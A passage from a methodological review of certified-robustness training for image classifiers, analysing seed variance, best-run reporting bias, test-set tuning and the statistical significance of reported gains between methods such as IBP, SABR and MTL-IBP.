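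If the methods vary by similar amounts, pooling them gives a more precise estimate of the standard deviation between seeds. It raises the degrees of freedom from two to 12, which narrows the 95% interval to 0.30–0.70 points at 2/255 and 0.25–0.58 points at 8/255.

Shi and colleagues provide a larger sample for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained each of the eight IBP variants in their CNN7 ablation five times on each schedule. They appear to have calculated their published standard deviations by dividing by n instead of n − 1, because some of their best runs are further from the mean than dividing by n − 1 would allow. Correcting for this raises the five-run deviations by 12%. The pooled standard deviation of certified accuracy is then 0.35 points for the 70-epoch schedule and 0.36 points (95% interval 0.29 to 0.48) for the 160-epoch schedule.

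This is close to the 0.35 points in *CTBENCH* at the same radius, even though Shi and colleagues used a shorter schedule and certified with interval bounds alone. A seed deviation of roughly 0.35 points at 8/255 is therefore fairly well established. The deviation in natural accuracy differs more between the two papers, with a pooled value of about 0.6 points in the runs of Shi and colleagues and 0.31 in *CTBENCH*.

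Averaging five runs makes moderate differences visible. Shi and colleagues tested five starting weights for their ramp regularizer on the 160-epoch schedule, with five runs each:

| Starting weight | Certified accuracy | Published deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33.56% | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 33.46% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 34.42% | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 34.58% | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 33.09% | 0.26 |

With a standard deviation of 0.36 points across seeds, the difference between two five-run means has a standard error of 0.23 points. The 0.16-point difference between regularization weights of 0.5 and 1.0 is smaller than that, so it could be due to seed variation. The other three weights give accuracies at least 0.86 points lower than a weight of 0.5 does. That is nearly four standard errors, so the loss from a much weaker or stronger regularizer is probably real.

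The network architecture may also affect stability. On MNIST at 0.4, Shi and colleagues trained ResNeXt, a deeper network with shortcut connections, three times with each method. The published deviation of certified accuracy was 0.94 points with plain IBP, 0.78 with CROWN-IBP and 0.17 with their own recipe. For CNN7, the deviations were 0.09, 0.22 and 0.13. If two methods were equally stable, a ratio as large as 0.94 to 0.17 would still appear in about 3% of comparisons. This pair is also among the most extreme in a large table, so it is only weak evidence that their recipe's regularizers and initialisation stabilise deep networks.

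In the three-seed reruns of Kaulen and colleagues, the largest deviation was 0.5 points, but they do not specify whether this is for natural or certified accuracy. If it is the largest of about 40 three-run deviations, one for each configuration on the four CIFAR-10 fronts at 2/255, the true value is probably near 0.25 points, because the largest of 40 such estimates is usually about twice the true value. A larger batch size or different settings could explain why this is lower than the pooled 0.42 from *CTBENCH*, but the interval for the *CTBENCH* figure extends down to 0.30, so the two may hardly differ.

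### Repeating a run with the same seed

On graphics processors, runs with the same seed can still differ noticeably, although Kaulen and colleagues give no figure for this effect alone.

The cause is the order in which numbers are added. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many threads and may combine the partial sums in a different order each time. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Such differences usually affect only the last digits of a gradient, but each update depends on the previous one, so they can grow.

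Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that, in ordinary training, changing a single bit of the starting weights caused as much disagreement between two runs as changing the seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2023) confirmed this result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the initial weights or the order of the data contributes more to the variation. If one bit can produce all of it, there may be no meaningful way to divide the variation between these sources.

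This also limits the benefit of giving every method the same seed, as Mao and colleagues did. An IBP run and an MTL-IBP run can start from identical weights, but their updates differ as soon as their losses do. If certified training is as sensitive to such differences as ordinary training is, most of the seed noise in the two results will be independent and will not cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

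### Sampling error from the test set

Even a single finished network has an uncertain accuracy, because researchers measure it on a limited number of images. The test sets in all five settings contain 10,000 images. A different 10,000 from the same source would give a slightly different result. For a network with certified accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

In every setting, the sampling error from using 10,000 test examples is larger than the pooled deviation across seeds. At 64% certified accuracy, the sampling error is √(0.64 × 0.36/10,000), or 0.48 points. It is 0.48 points at 35%, 0.41 at 22%, 0.24 at 93.8% and 0.13 at 98.3%.

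Part of the sampling error cancels when two networks are compared on the same test images, because both tend to fail on the same ones. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six CIFAR-10 networks could be certified on each image at 2/255. All six succeeded on 4,311 images and all six failed on 2,350. If the networks had failed independently, these counts would have been about 507 and 35.

Based on the full set of counts, any two of these networks have, on average, 15.1% of the images certified for only one of them. The standard error of the difference between their certified accuracies is therefore about √(0.151/10,000), or 0.39 percentage points. It would be 0.68 points if each network had a separate test set.

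The sampling formula is a poor guide to variation between seeds, which comes only from images that some runs certify and others do not. Suppose every run certifies the same half of the test images and fails to certify the other half. Certified accuracy is then exactly 50% for every seed, although the formula gives a sampling error of 0.5 points.

### Is a lucky network a better network?

When one seed gives higher accuracy than another, its network may be better in general or may just have done better on these particular test images. Jordan separated the two possibilities for ordinary training by training a small residual network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% natural accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, which is smaller than the 0.23 points the sampling formula gives at this accuracy.

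Let qᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If errors on different images are independent of each other across runs, the variance of test accuracy is

V_ind = (1/n²) · Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

For the 64-epoch networks this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost the whole of the observed 0.149. Jordan proved that the remainder, slightly rescaled, is an unbiased estimate of how much the networks' true accuracy varies:

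V_true = (n/(n − 1)) · (V_test − V_ind).

Here V_test is the observed variance on the test set, and true accuracy is accuracy on the whole distribution the test images come from. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 points, so nearly all the variation between seeds came from chance on the particular test images.

Jordan also checked this by splitting the test set in half. The best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Choosing the best-scoring seed would therefore have raised the published number without giving a noticeably better network.

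Networks trained for only four epochs were an exception. Their standard deviation was 0.56 points in test-set accuracy and 0.52 points in true accuracy, so they differed in quality. A large language model with unstable fine-tuning was another exception, with standard deviations of 2.24 points on the test set and 2.08 points in true accuracy. True accuracy also varied more when the test images differed in kind from the training images. For networks trained on ordinary photographs, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.257 points on a set of sketches, compared with 0.034 points on photographs.

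Certified training may be another exception. Two runs disagree on image i with probability 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). If d is the average of this probability over all n images, the independent part of the seed deviation is √(d/(2n)). Two runs of one method should disagree on fewer images than two networks trained with different methods, so the disagreement between methods is a rough upper limit for d. It is 15.1% at 2/255 and 11.2% at 8/255.

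| Setting | Independent part, at most | Pooled seed deviation | Implied deviation in true certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

By this estimate, a substantial part of the seed variation reflects real differences between the networks. The evidence is not conclusive, because the 95% intervals for the two pooled deviations start at 0.30 and 0.25, barely above the independent part. The five-run data from Shi and colleagues at 8/255 support the same conclusion slightly more strongly, with an interval that starts at 0.29.

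A split-half test on certified networks could settle the question. If the estimates in the table are right, the two halves should have a correlation of about 0.4, while Jordan's 64-epoch figures imply about 0.03.

### Much larger variation in ordinary networks

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) ran a split-half test of certified robustness, but on networks that had not undergone certified training. They trained ten small four-layer residual networks on MNIST and ten on pictures of the surface of Mars, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale, where the task is to detect frost. They used ordinary cross-entropy loss on the training images and stopped training once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars data.

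For each network, Le and Cao tried to verify the first 100 test images with α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, allowing five minutes per image. Their measure differs slightly from certified accuracy because they count an image as certified if the prediction provably stays the same throughout the box, even if it is wrong. They chose radii over which the certified share falls from high to low. For the correlations in the last column of the table, they compared each network's results on the first 50 images with its results on the other 50.

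| Data | Radius | Mean certified share | Seed deviation in points | Split-half correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
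| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

The largest deviation, 28.9 points on MNIST, is more than 40 times the largest in *CTBENCH*. Natural accuracy hardly varied, with a deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars data. The stopping rule partly explains this, because it ends every run soon after the network reaches the same accuracy threshold. It may also have increased the variation in robustness, since some networks probably trained longer than others before reaching the threshold.

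On MNIST, the networks differ greatly in their robustness at these radii, and testing more images would not reduce the variation. The small number of test images can't explain it, because the standard deviation across seeds could not exceed 5 points if the outcomes on 100 images were independent across runs. The split-half correlations are also at least 0.966, so networks that do well on one half of the images do well on the other.

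Chance is a simple explanation for much of the difference in correlation between the datasets. With only 50 images in each half, it adds several points of noise to each result. This noise is small compared with a deviation of 28.9 points but about as large as one of 6 points, so it lowers the correlation much more on the Mars data. Le and Cao give a less simple explanation, interpreting the lower correlations on the Mars data as a sign that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on new ones.

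A standard correction estimates the share of the variance over all 100 images that is common to both halves as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. At a radius of 0.0006, r is 0.311 and the share is 47%, which still leaves a real standard deviation between networks of about 4 points. With only ten networks, the estimate of r is rough, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.79. The Mars data are therefore compatible with real differences between networks that are smaller than on MNIST and harder to detect with so few images.

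### Why the radius matters so much

On MNIST, the mean certified share falls from 81.6% to 22.3% as the radius grows from 0.006 to 0.008, or by about 30 points for every 0.001, so a small difference in robustness produces a large difference in the certified share. If the networks' curves have the same shape and differ only in the radius at which they fall, a deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a deviation of about 0.001 in that radius, or 14%. The true figure is probably lower, because averaging curves that fall at different radii makes the mean curve less steep than the individual ones.

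Near the usual test radii, the certified accuracy of networks from certified training falls much more slowly as the radius grows. The CROWN-IBP network that Zhang and colleagues trained on MNIST at 0.4 loses 8.5 points of certified accuracy between radii of 0.2 and 0.4, or about 0.04 points per 0.001. That is roughly 1/700 of the rate in Le and Cao's experiment. If the radius at which this network reaches a given certified accuracy varied by 14% between seeds, its certified accuracy at 0.3 would vary by about 1.8 points.

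The pooled deviation in *CTBENCH* at that radius is only 0.12 points, which corresponds to about a 1% variation in the radius. These numbers are approximate because the comparison mixes networks from two papers. The flatter curve seems to explain most but not all of the difference, and certified training also seems to make the networks more alike in their robustness.

The two training objectives plausibly explain this. Cross-entropy on unperturbed images does not depend on the network's outputs elsewhere in the perturbation box, so two networks can reach the same loss with very different margins against perturbations. A bound-based loss penalises small worst-case margins directly, which pushes every run towards a similar level of robustness.

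Verification may add to the variation between seeds in ordinarily trained networks, which are harder to verify than networks from certified training. One network may have a smaller share of images certified because the verifier runs out of time on more of them, even if the network is about as robust as the others. Attacking every image would help show how much of the variation comes from the verifier.

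The 28.9-point figure therefore doesn't estimate the noise in certified-training results, although Le and Cao compare it with the gains claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness. The repeated runs by Shi and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues are much better evidence of that noise. Le and Cao's experiment does show that models with similar natural accuracy can differ in certified robustness, and that a deviation measured at one radius may not apply at another.

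Networks from certified training could behave more like ordinary networks when the loss relies very little on bounds, or when the test radius is far above the training radius. Certified accuracy drops sharply when regularization is too weak, so small differences between runs could matter more there, as they did in the near-collapsed IBP runs of Jovanović and colleagues. The deviations in *CTBENCH* come from tuned configurations with high certified accuracy, so they may understate the noise in a search that also tries much weaker regularization.

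## How often do papers report variance or test these choices?

Most of the main papers on certified training report a single certified accuracy for each method and setting. The clearest exception is Shi and colleagues, who report means and standard deviations over several seeds in their results tables. They also repeated most of the runs that varied the schedule and the regularization, which other groups rarely did.

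### What each paper reports

Three papers introduced the surrogate losses. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2023) proposed SABR in *Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need*. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) proposed TAPS and STAPS in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) proposed MTL-IBP in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*.

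In the table, † marks what Mao and colleagues say in CTBENCH about other groups' papers. A dash means that the point is undetermined, and the paper may still address it.

| Paper | Seeds | Headline number | Spread across seeds | Settings varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | – | one number per radius | – | ramp, training radius |
| Zhang and colleagues | not stated in the main text | best of three κ settings | none in the main results | ramp length, κ |
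| Xu and colleagues | three† | best run† | – | – |
| Shi and colleagues | five on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one on Tiny ImageNet | mean and best run | standard deviations in the results tables | ramp, total epochs, ramp regularizer |
| SABR paper | three† | best run† | – | size of the small box† |
| TAPS paper | three† | best run† | – | – |
| MTL-IBP paper | three† | best run† | – | α† |
| CTBENCH | one, with three in an appendix | single run with a fixed seed | standard deviations in an appendix | L1 weight, trade-off parameters |
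| Kaulen and colleagues | one per configuration, with three in a later check | single runs selected from 300 | error bars in an appendix | all of these jointly, except total epochs |

The table omits an earlier paper by De Palma and colleagues, *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), because CTBENCH's comparison does not include its method.

Few of the experiments in the last column include repeated runs, apart from those by Shi and colleagues. They are also the only group in the table known to have varied the total number of epochs.

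The vertical bars in Zhang and colleagues' plots of ramp length extend from the best to the worst of eight architectures. They are easy to misread as error bars over repeated runs. An appendix mentions that IBP results can vary widely with the initial weights but doesn't quantify the variation.

### Eleven papers without confidence intervals

Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness and found no confidence intervals or other estimates of uncertainty in any of them. They also recorded the largest improvement in any experiment from each paper, and these ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points.

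They do not explain how they chose the 11 papers. Even if the papers were a random sample, finding none that report an interval would be compatible with up to 24% of all such papers reporting one (at 95% confidence). The list also leaves out Shi and colleagues and Jovanović and colleagues, who both report standard deviations over seeds.

Only three of the 11 papers train on propagated bounds: the CROWN-IBP paper by Zhang and colleagues, the SABR paper, and a 2020 paper by Balunović and Vechev. Salman and colleagues (2019) and Cullen and colleagues (2022) work on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Most of the others build networks whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. The survey therefore contains little evidence about bound-based training.

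The entry for Zhang and colleagues, 9.85 points, matches their results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CROWN-IBP had a verified error of 46.03%, compared with 55.88% for IBP, a figure they quote from Gowal and colleagues. The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline at 2/255 | Verified error | Gain of CROWN-IBP in points |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, quoted from Gowal and colleagues | 55.88% | 9.85 |
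| IBP, best rerun by Zhang and colleagues | 55.19% | 9.16 |
| CAP | 46.11% | 0.08 |

The gain of 9.85 is the largest over IBP, but in the same paper CROWN-IBP beats CAP, another earlier method, by 36 points on MNIST at 0.3.

The 7.26-point entry for SABR is harder to trace. Mao and colleagues list SABR's published certified accuracy at 2/255 as 62.84%, which is 9.99 points above the published result for IBP and 8.87 above the one for CROWN-IBP. In their other four settings, SABR leads either method by at most 2.6 points. The 7.26 probably comes from a comparison with another baseline, but these figures aren't enough to confirm that.

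### Is the published number the best of three?

Mao and colleagues state that earlier papers published the best of three runs. They know this first-hand for SABR and TAPS, because Yuhao Mao is the first author of the TAPS paper and Martin Vechev co-wrote both papers. The published numbers for the older methods only partly fit the statement.

Shi and colleagues trained five networks with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and report both the best result, 34.97%, and the average, 34.42%. Some later papers quote only the best result.

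Mao and colleagues credit the published CROWN-IBP figures to Xu and colleagues. Three of the five figures, those for MNIST at both radii and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, are identical to results of Zhang and colleagues. Each of these three is the best result from three κ settings. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the settings gave 53.97%, 49.47% and 53.57%, and the first became the headline number. The results were therefore selected among configurations, and the main text does not state whether they were also selected among seeds.

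Papers can also introduce errors when they quote earlier results. For SABR on MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues give the published certified accuracy as 93.40%, while Kaulen and colleagues give it as 92.98%. The lower number is also the published CROWN-IBP result, so it may be a copying error.

If papers publish their best runs, reruns of the same configurations should usually come out lower. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published CIFAR-10 configurations with their own code and certified them with CROWN:

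| Configuration | Published | Rerun | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 51.35% | 50.09% | −1.26 |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 34.64% | 32.33% | −2.31 |
| IBP, 2/255 | 52.85% | 53.21% | +0.36 |
| IBP, 8/255 | 34.97% | 33.63% | −1.34 |

Three of the four differences they call negligible are larger than selecting the best seed would normally produce. In the last row, Shi and colleagues' best run was 0.55 points above their average, and accounting for that selection leaves a shortfall of 0.79. The verifier may explain part of the rest, because CROWN can be looser than interval bounds on networks trained with IBP. For one such network at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues found a verified error of 82.68% with CROWN and 73.34% with interval bounds. Differences between the two code bases may also contribute.

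In one rerun, Mao and colleagues used the published settings for IBP on MNIST at 0.3, and their code reached 93.18%, slightly above the published 93.10%. Further tuning raised this to 93.80%, so tuning mattered much more here than any selection of seeds.

### What choosing the best run adds

The factor of 0.85 given earlier for the best of three runs follows from the gaps between runs. For two independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gap is 2σ/√π. Three draws form three pairs, and their gaps always add up to twice the distance from the lowest draw to the highest. The average of that distance is therefore

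(3/2) · 2σ/√π = 3σ/√π.

By symmetry, the highest draw is on average half this distance above the mean, or 3σ/(2√π) ≈ 0.85σ. The next table gives the bias for other numbers of runs. Its last column uses σ = 0.37 points, the standard deviation measured across seeds for MTL-IBP at 2/255.

| Runs | Average excess of the best run | In points, for σ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.21 |
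| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.31 |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.57 |

Running more seeds makes the mean more accurate but increases the bias of the best run. If two methods have the same standard deviation across seeds and both papers report the best of three runs, the bias cancels on average. If a group reports the best of three runs for its own method but reruns the baseline only once, the new method appears about 0.3 points better even when the two are equally good.

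For plain IBP at 8/255, the size of the improvement can depend on whether one compares single runs or averages. Mao and colleagues obtained 35.28% in their headline run and 34.99% on average over three seeds. Their average is 0.57 points above that of Shi and colleagues, and this is the only one of the three possible comparisons here that treats both papers alike. Compared with Shi and colleagues' best run, the improvement is 0.31 points for the headline run and 0.02 for the average.

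To test whether their improvements are significant, Mao and colleagues compare their average with the published number, which is the least favourable of these comparisons. They report that the difference exceeds three standard deviations in most cases. For certified accuracy, it does so in 15 of the 30 combinations of method and setting, or 15 of the 23 in which their average was higher. None of the 15 is on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The published numbers are probably best runs, so the test tends to understate the real improvements.

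### Tuning on the test set

Besides seeds, researchers also select learning rates, L1 weights and trade-off parameters, and in this field they commonly do so by looking at accuracy on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice "clearly problematic" and name CTBENCH and the paper by Shi and colleagues as examples, but they follow it in their main experiments to keep their results comparable.

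Mao and colleagues write that they certify on the validation set, as earlier papers do. Researchers normally tune on a validation set and report the final result on a separate test set. Here the same images serve both purposes, which the term "validation set" can hide.

The final score is then too high, because the chosen configuration may have had a lucky training run and may also suit these images better than new ones. As with comparisons between methods, using one fixed seed throughout does not remove the luck.

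The number of configurations in the search sets a rough limit on the effect of lucky runs. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues list values that allow 84 combinations for plain IBP and 252 for MTL-IBP, which has an extra parameter with three values. If all the combinations were equally good and differed only by seed noise of 0.42 points, the best of 84 would be about 1.0 points above the average, and the best of 252 about 1.2 points. MTL-IBP would therefore gain less than 0.2 points over IBP from having three times as many combinations. The real bias should be smaller than this calculation suggests, because the combinations do differ in quality and Mao and colleagues used judgement to narrow the search.

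Kaulen and colleagues tested the effect of tuning on the test set by repeating their CIFAR-10 search with a random fifth of the training images as a validation set. They then certified the selected networks on the test images, with the usual limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At 2/255, the trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy were strictly worse than with test-set tuning for all four methods. At 8/255, they were almost always worse. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

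A search that optimises test accuracy directly has an advantage on the test images, so the size of the gap is more informative than its direction. However, part of the gap may come from having less training data. Setting aside a fifth of the 50,000 training images leaves 40,000, and the description of the experiment doesn't mention retraining the selected networks on the full set. Retraining the selected configurations on all 50,000 images would separate the effect of having less data from the advantage of optimising on the test set.

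### What the tuning aimed for

A reader also needs to know which quantity a group tried to maximise. Kaulen and colleagues report that most papers disclose neither what they tuned for nor how, citing the SABR and TAPS papers, Shi and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues. The criticism seems a little harsh on Zhang and colleagues, who report results for all three κ settings and state that they did not tune the share of CROWN-IBP bounds.

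The groups that do disclose an objective chose different ones. Mao and colleagues maximised certified accuracy, while De Palma and colleagues maximised the sum of natural and certified accuracy. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, each result is better by its own standard:

| Result | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | 80.11% | 63.24% | 143.35 |
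| Mao and colleagues | 78.82% | 64.41% | 143.23 |

The second result looks like an improvement of 1.17 points if one compares only certified accuracy, although the sum is slightly lower.

Mao and colleagues give a detailed but incomplete account of their tuning. The list of L1 weights they searched starts at 10⁻⁶, but the weight they selected for all six certified methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is zero.

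### Does cost explain the missing repeats?

The usual reason for running few seeds is the amount of computation required. Kaulen and colleagues write that training each configuration several times during the search would be computationally infeasible. Mao and colleagues say that papers quote each other's results instead of rerunning the baselines because rerunning them takes so much computation. Le and Cao kept their study small because verification is so computationally demanding.

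This is a good reason not to repeat every trial in a search with hundreds of configurations, but a weaker reason not to repeat the final one. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Mao and colleagues needed about 7.5 times as long to certify a network as to train it, so training and certifying two more networks would take about as long as 17 training runs. By comparison, Kaulen and colleagues say the tuning in CTBENCH took up to 250 evaluations.

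When a group has trained three networks and publishes only the best, limited compute is an even weaker explanation for not reporting the mean. The group would not need to train anything further, and would only have to certify the other two networks if it had not already done so.

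## Are the reported differences between methods larger than the noise?

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, the best method beats plain IBP by about eight points, far more than changing the seed can produce. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and MNIST at 0.3, the leading methods are too close together to rank. Even a statistically significant gain isn't enough to show that the method caused it, because retuning an older method has sometimes raised its result by more than the gain.

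### One comparison worked through

Welch's t-test compares the gap between two averages with the scatter of the runs behind them. It doesn't assume that both methods scatter equally. With n runs per method, means x̄₁ and x̄₂, and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the test statistic is

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n).

The denominator is the standard error of the difference. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the three-seed results of Mao and colleagues are 64.00 ± 0.37 for MTL-IBP and 55.32 ± 0.68 for IBP, so

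t = 8.68 / √(0.1369/3 + 0.4624/3) = 8.68 / 0.447 = 19.4.

The value that t must exceed depends on the degrees of freedom, which Welch's method estimates as

ν = (a + b)² / (a²/(n − 1) + b²/(n − 1)), where a = s₁²/n and b = s₂²/n.

Here a is 0.0456, b is 0.1541 and ν is 3.1. With so few degrees of freedom, t must exceed about 3.1 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 for a large number of runs. The observed t of 19.4 is far above that, and the 95% interval for MTL-IBP's lead is 7.3 to 10.1 points.

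SABR averaged 63.62%, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. MTL-IBP's average was 0.38 points higher, which gives t = 0.38/0.249 = 1.5, below the roughly 3.0 needed for significance at the 5% level. Two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 22% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 1.1 points, so the test doesn't show that the methods are equal either. In the single-seed main results, MTL-IBP led SABR by 0.80 points, more than twice its lead in the averages.

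### All the pairs in each setting

Six methods form 15 pairs per setting. With the pooled seed deviation s from earlier and its 12 degrees of freedom, two three-run means differ significantly at the 5% level if the gap exceeds

2.18 · s · √(2/3).

This threshold is right only for a pair chosen in advance. Someone who compares all 15 pairs may find some differences by luck, even among equally good methods. Tukey's test keeps the chance of one or more such false differences across all 15 pairs at 5%, which raises the threshold to 4.75 · s/√3.

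| Setting | Threshold for one pair, in points | Threshold for all pairs, in points | Pairs above the first | Pairs above the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

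At 2/255, MTL-IBP, STAPS and SABR score highest and are indistinguishable from one another. TAPS is more than two points behind them, and CROWN-IBP and IBP are much further behind. CROWN-IBP's 1.37-point lead over IBP exceeds both thresholds in the table but narrowly fails Welch's test (t = 2.7, with 2.8 needed). The thresholds use a pooled deviation, which is smaller than the measured deviations of these two methods, the largest in this setting.

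On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP leads the runner-up, STAPS, by 5.46 points (t = 29). Plain IBP is clearly last. The other four methods lie within 0.9 points of each other, and among them only the gap between STAPS and SABR passes the stricter threshold.

A statistically significant difference can still be small. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, TAPS beats IBP by 0.25 percentage points with t = 8.7. Seed noise is unlikely to explain this difference, but it amounts to only 25 of the 10,000 test images.

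All these tests cover seed variation only. They make no allowance for the sampling error from the choice of test images.

### How averaging changes the order

STAPS ranks fifth of six methods in Mao and colleagues' main results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but first by the mean over three seeds. The table gives certified accuracy, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 8/255, one seed | CIFAR-10 8/255, mean | MNIST 0.3, one seed | MNIST 0.3, mean |
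|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 35.28% (3) | 34.99% (3) | 93.80% (4) | 93.82% (3) |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.59% (6) | 32.49% (6) | 93.90% (2) | 93.84% (2) |
| SABR | 35.34% (2) | 34.97% (4) | 93.68% (5) | 93.64% (5) |
| TAPS | 35.25% (4) | 34.89% (5) | 93.95% (1) | 93.90% (1) |
| STAPS | 35.11% (5) | 35.32% (1) | 93.64% (6) | 93.60% (6) |
| MTL-IBP | 35.41% (1) | 35.23% (2) | 93.90% (2) | 93.82% (3) |

At 8/255, the means of the five methods other than CROWN-IBP are within 0.43 points of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. Seed noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.22 points if the five methods were exactly equal, so the data show no sign that they differ. STAPS's first place is no better supported than MTL-IBP's was. If the five methods were equally good, the same one would come first again in only a fifth of new sets of runs.

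CROWN-IBP, however, falls 2.40 points behind the next method, a gap far larger than either threshold. Later results suggest that this may be because its configuration was poor.

The order of the methods on MNIST at 0.3 hardly changes when results are averaged over three runs, but this is weak evidence that the order is stable, because the headline run is almost certainly one of the three. The best and worst methods differ by 0.30 points, or 30 images, and no pair passes Tukey's threshold. An analysis of variance across all six methods gives F = 3.0, just below the 3.1 needed for significance, so SABR and STAPS may be slightly worse here than the rest. TAPS leads plain IBP by 0.08 points with t = 0.9, which is no evidence of an advantage.

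### Gains over the literature and the three-deviation claim

Mao and colleagues claim that their improvements over published numbers exceed three standard deviations in most cases. For certified accuracy, this is true in only half of the 30 comparisons.

The natural accuracy results support the claim less well. Natural accuracy rose by more than three deviations in 8 of 30 comparisons, which brings the total to 23 of 60. It fell by more than three deviations in six others, four of them on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. There, for example, CROWN-IBP gained 2.72 points of certified accuracy but lost 3.96 points of natural accuracy. Some of the certified gains therefore come from trading natural accuracy for certified accuracy.

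A gap of three standard deviations is also weaker evidence than usual when the standard deviation, s, is estimated from only three runs. Suppose the published number comes from one ordinary run of an equally good recipe. The gap between it and the new three-run mean has a standard error of s√(1 + 1/3), so a gap of 3s gives t = 2.6 with two degrees of freedom. Chance alone produces a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 12% of the time. If the standard deviation were known precisely, the figure would be about 1%.

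If the published baselines are the best of three runs, they are biased upward, and comparing against them understates any real improvement at 2/255 by about 0.36 points. The standard deviation of the best of three runs is also smaller, about 0.75 times that of a single run.

The next table recounts the comparisons under both assumptions. It uses the pooled deviations and a 5% level, and the last column is approximate.

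| Setting | Mean above published | By more than three deviations | Significant if the baseline is an ordinary run | Significant if the baseline is the best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5 of 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6 of 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5 of 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 5 of 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 23 of 30 | 15 | 12 | 20 |

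The number of significant gains thus depends on how the original groups chose their runs. The count of 20 in the last column is probably too high, because not every baseline is the best of three seeds. Some CROWN-IBP figures, for instance, are the best of three κ settings.

Common tuning helped the three older methods most, which reduces the newer ones' advantage. IBP, CROWN-IBP and SABR each have four of the 15 gains above three deviations, while TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP have one each.

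### Retuning an old method or inventing a new one

The next table shows how much of the lead over IBP remained after retuning. The lead is the highest certified accuracy of any method minus that of IBP, in percentage points. The table gives it first for the published numbers and then for the single-seed results of Mao and colleagues.

| Setting | Published lead over IBP | Lead after retuning | IBP's own gain from retuning |
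|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 3.14 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 1.95 |

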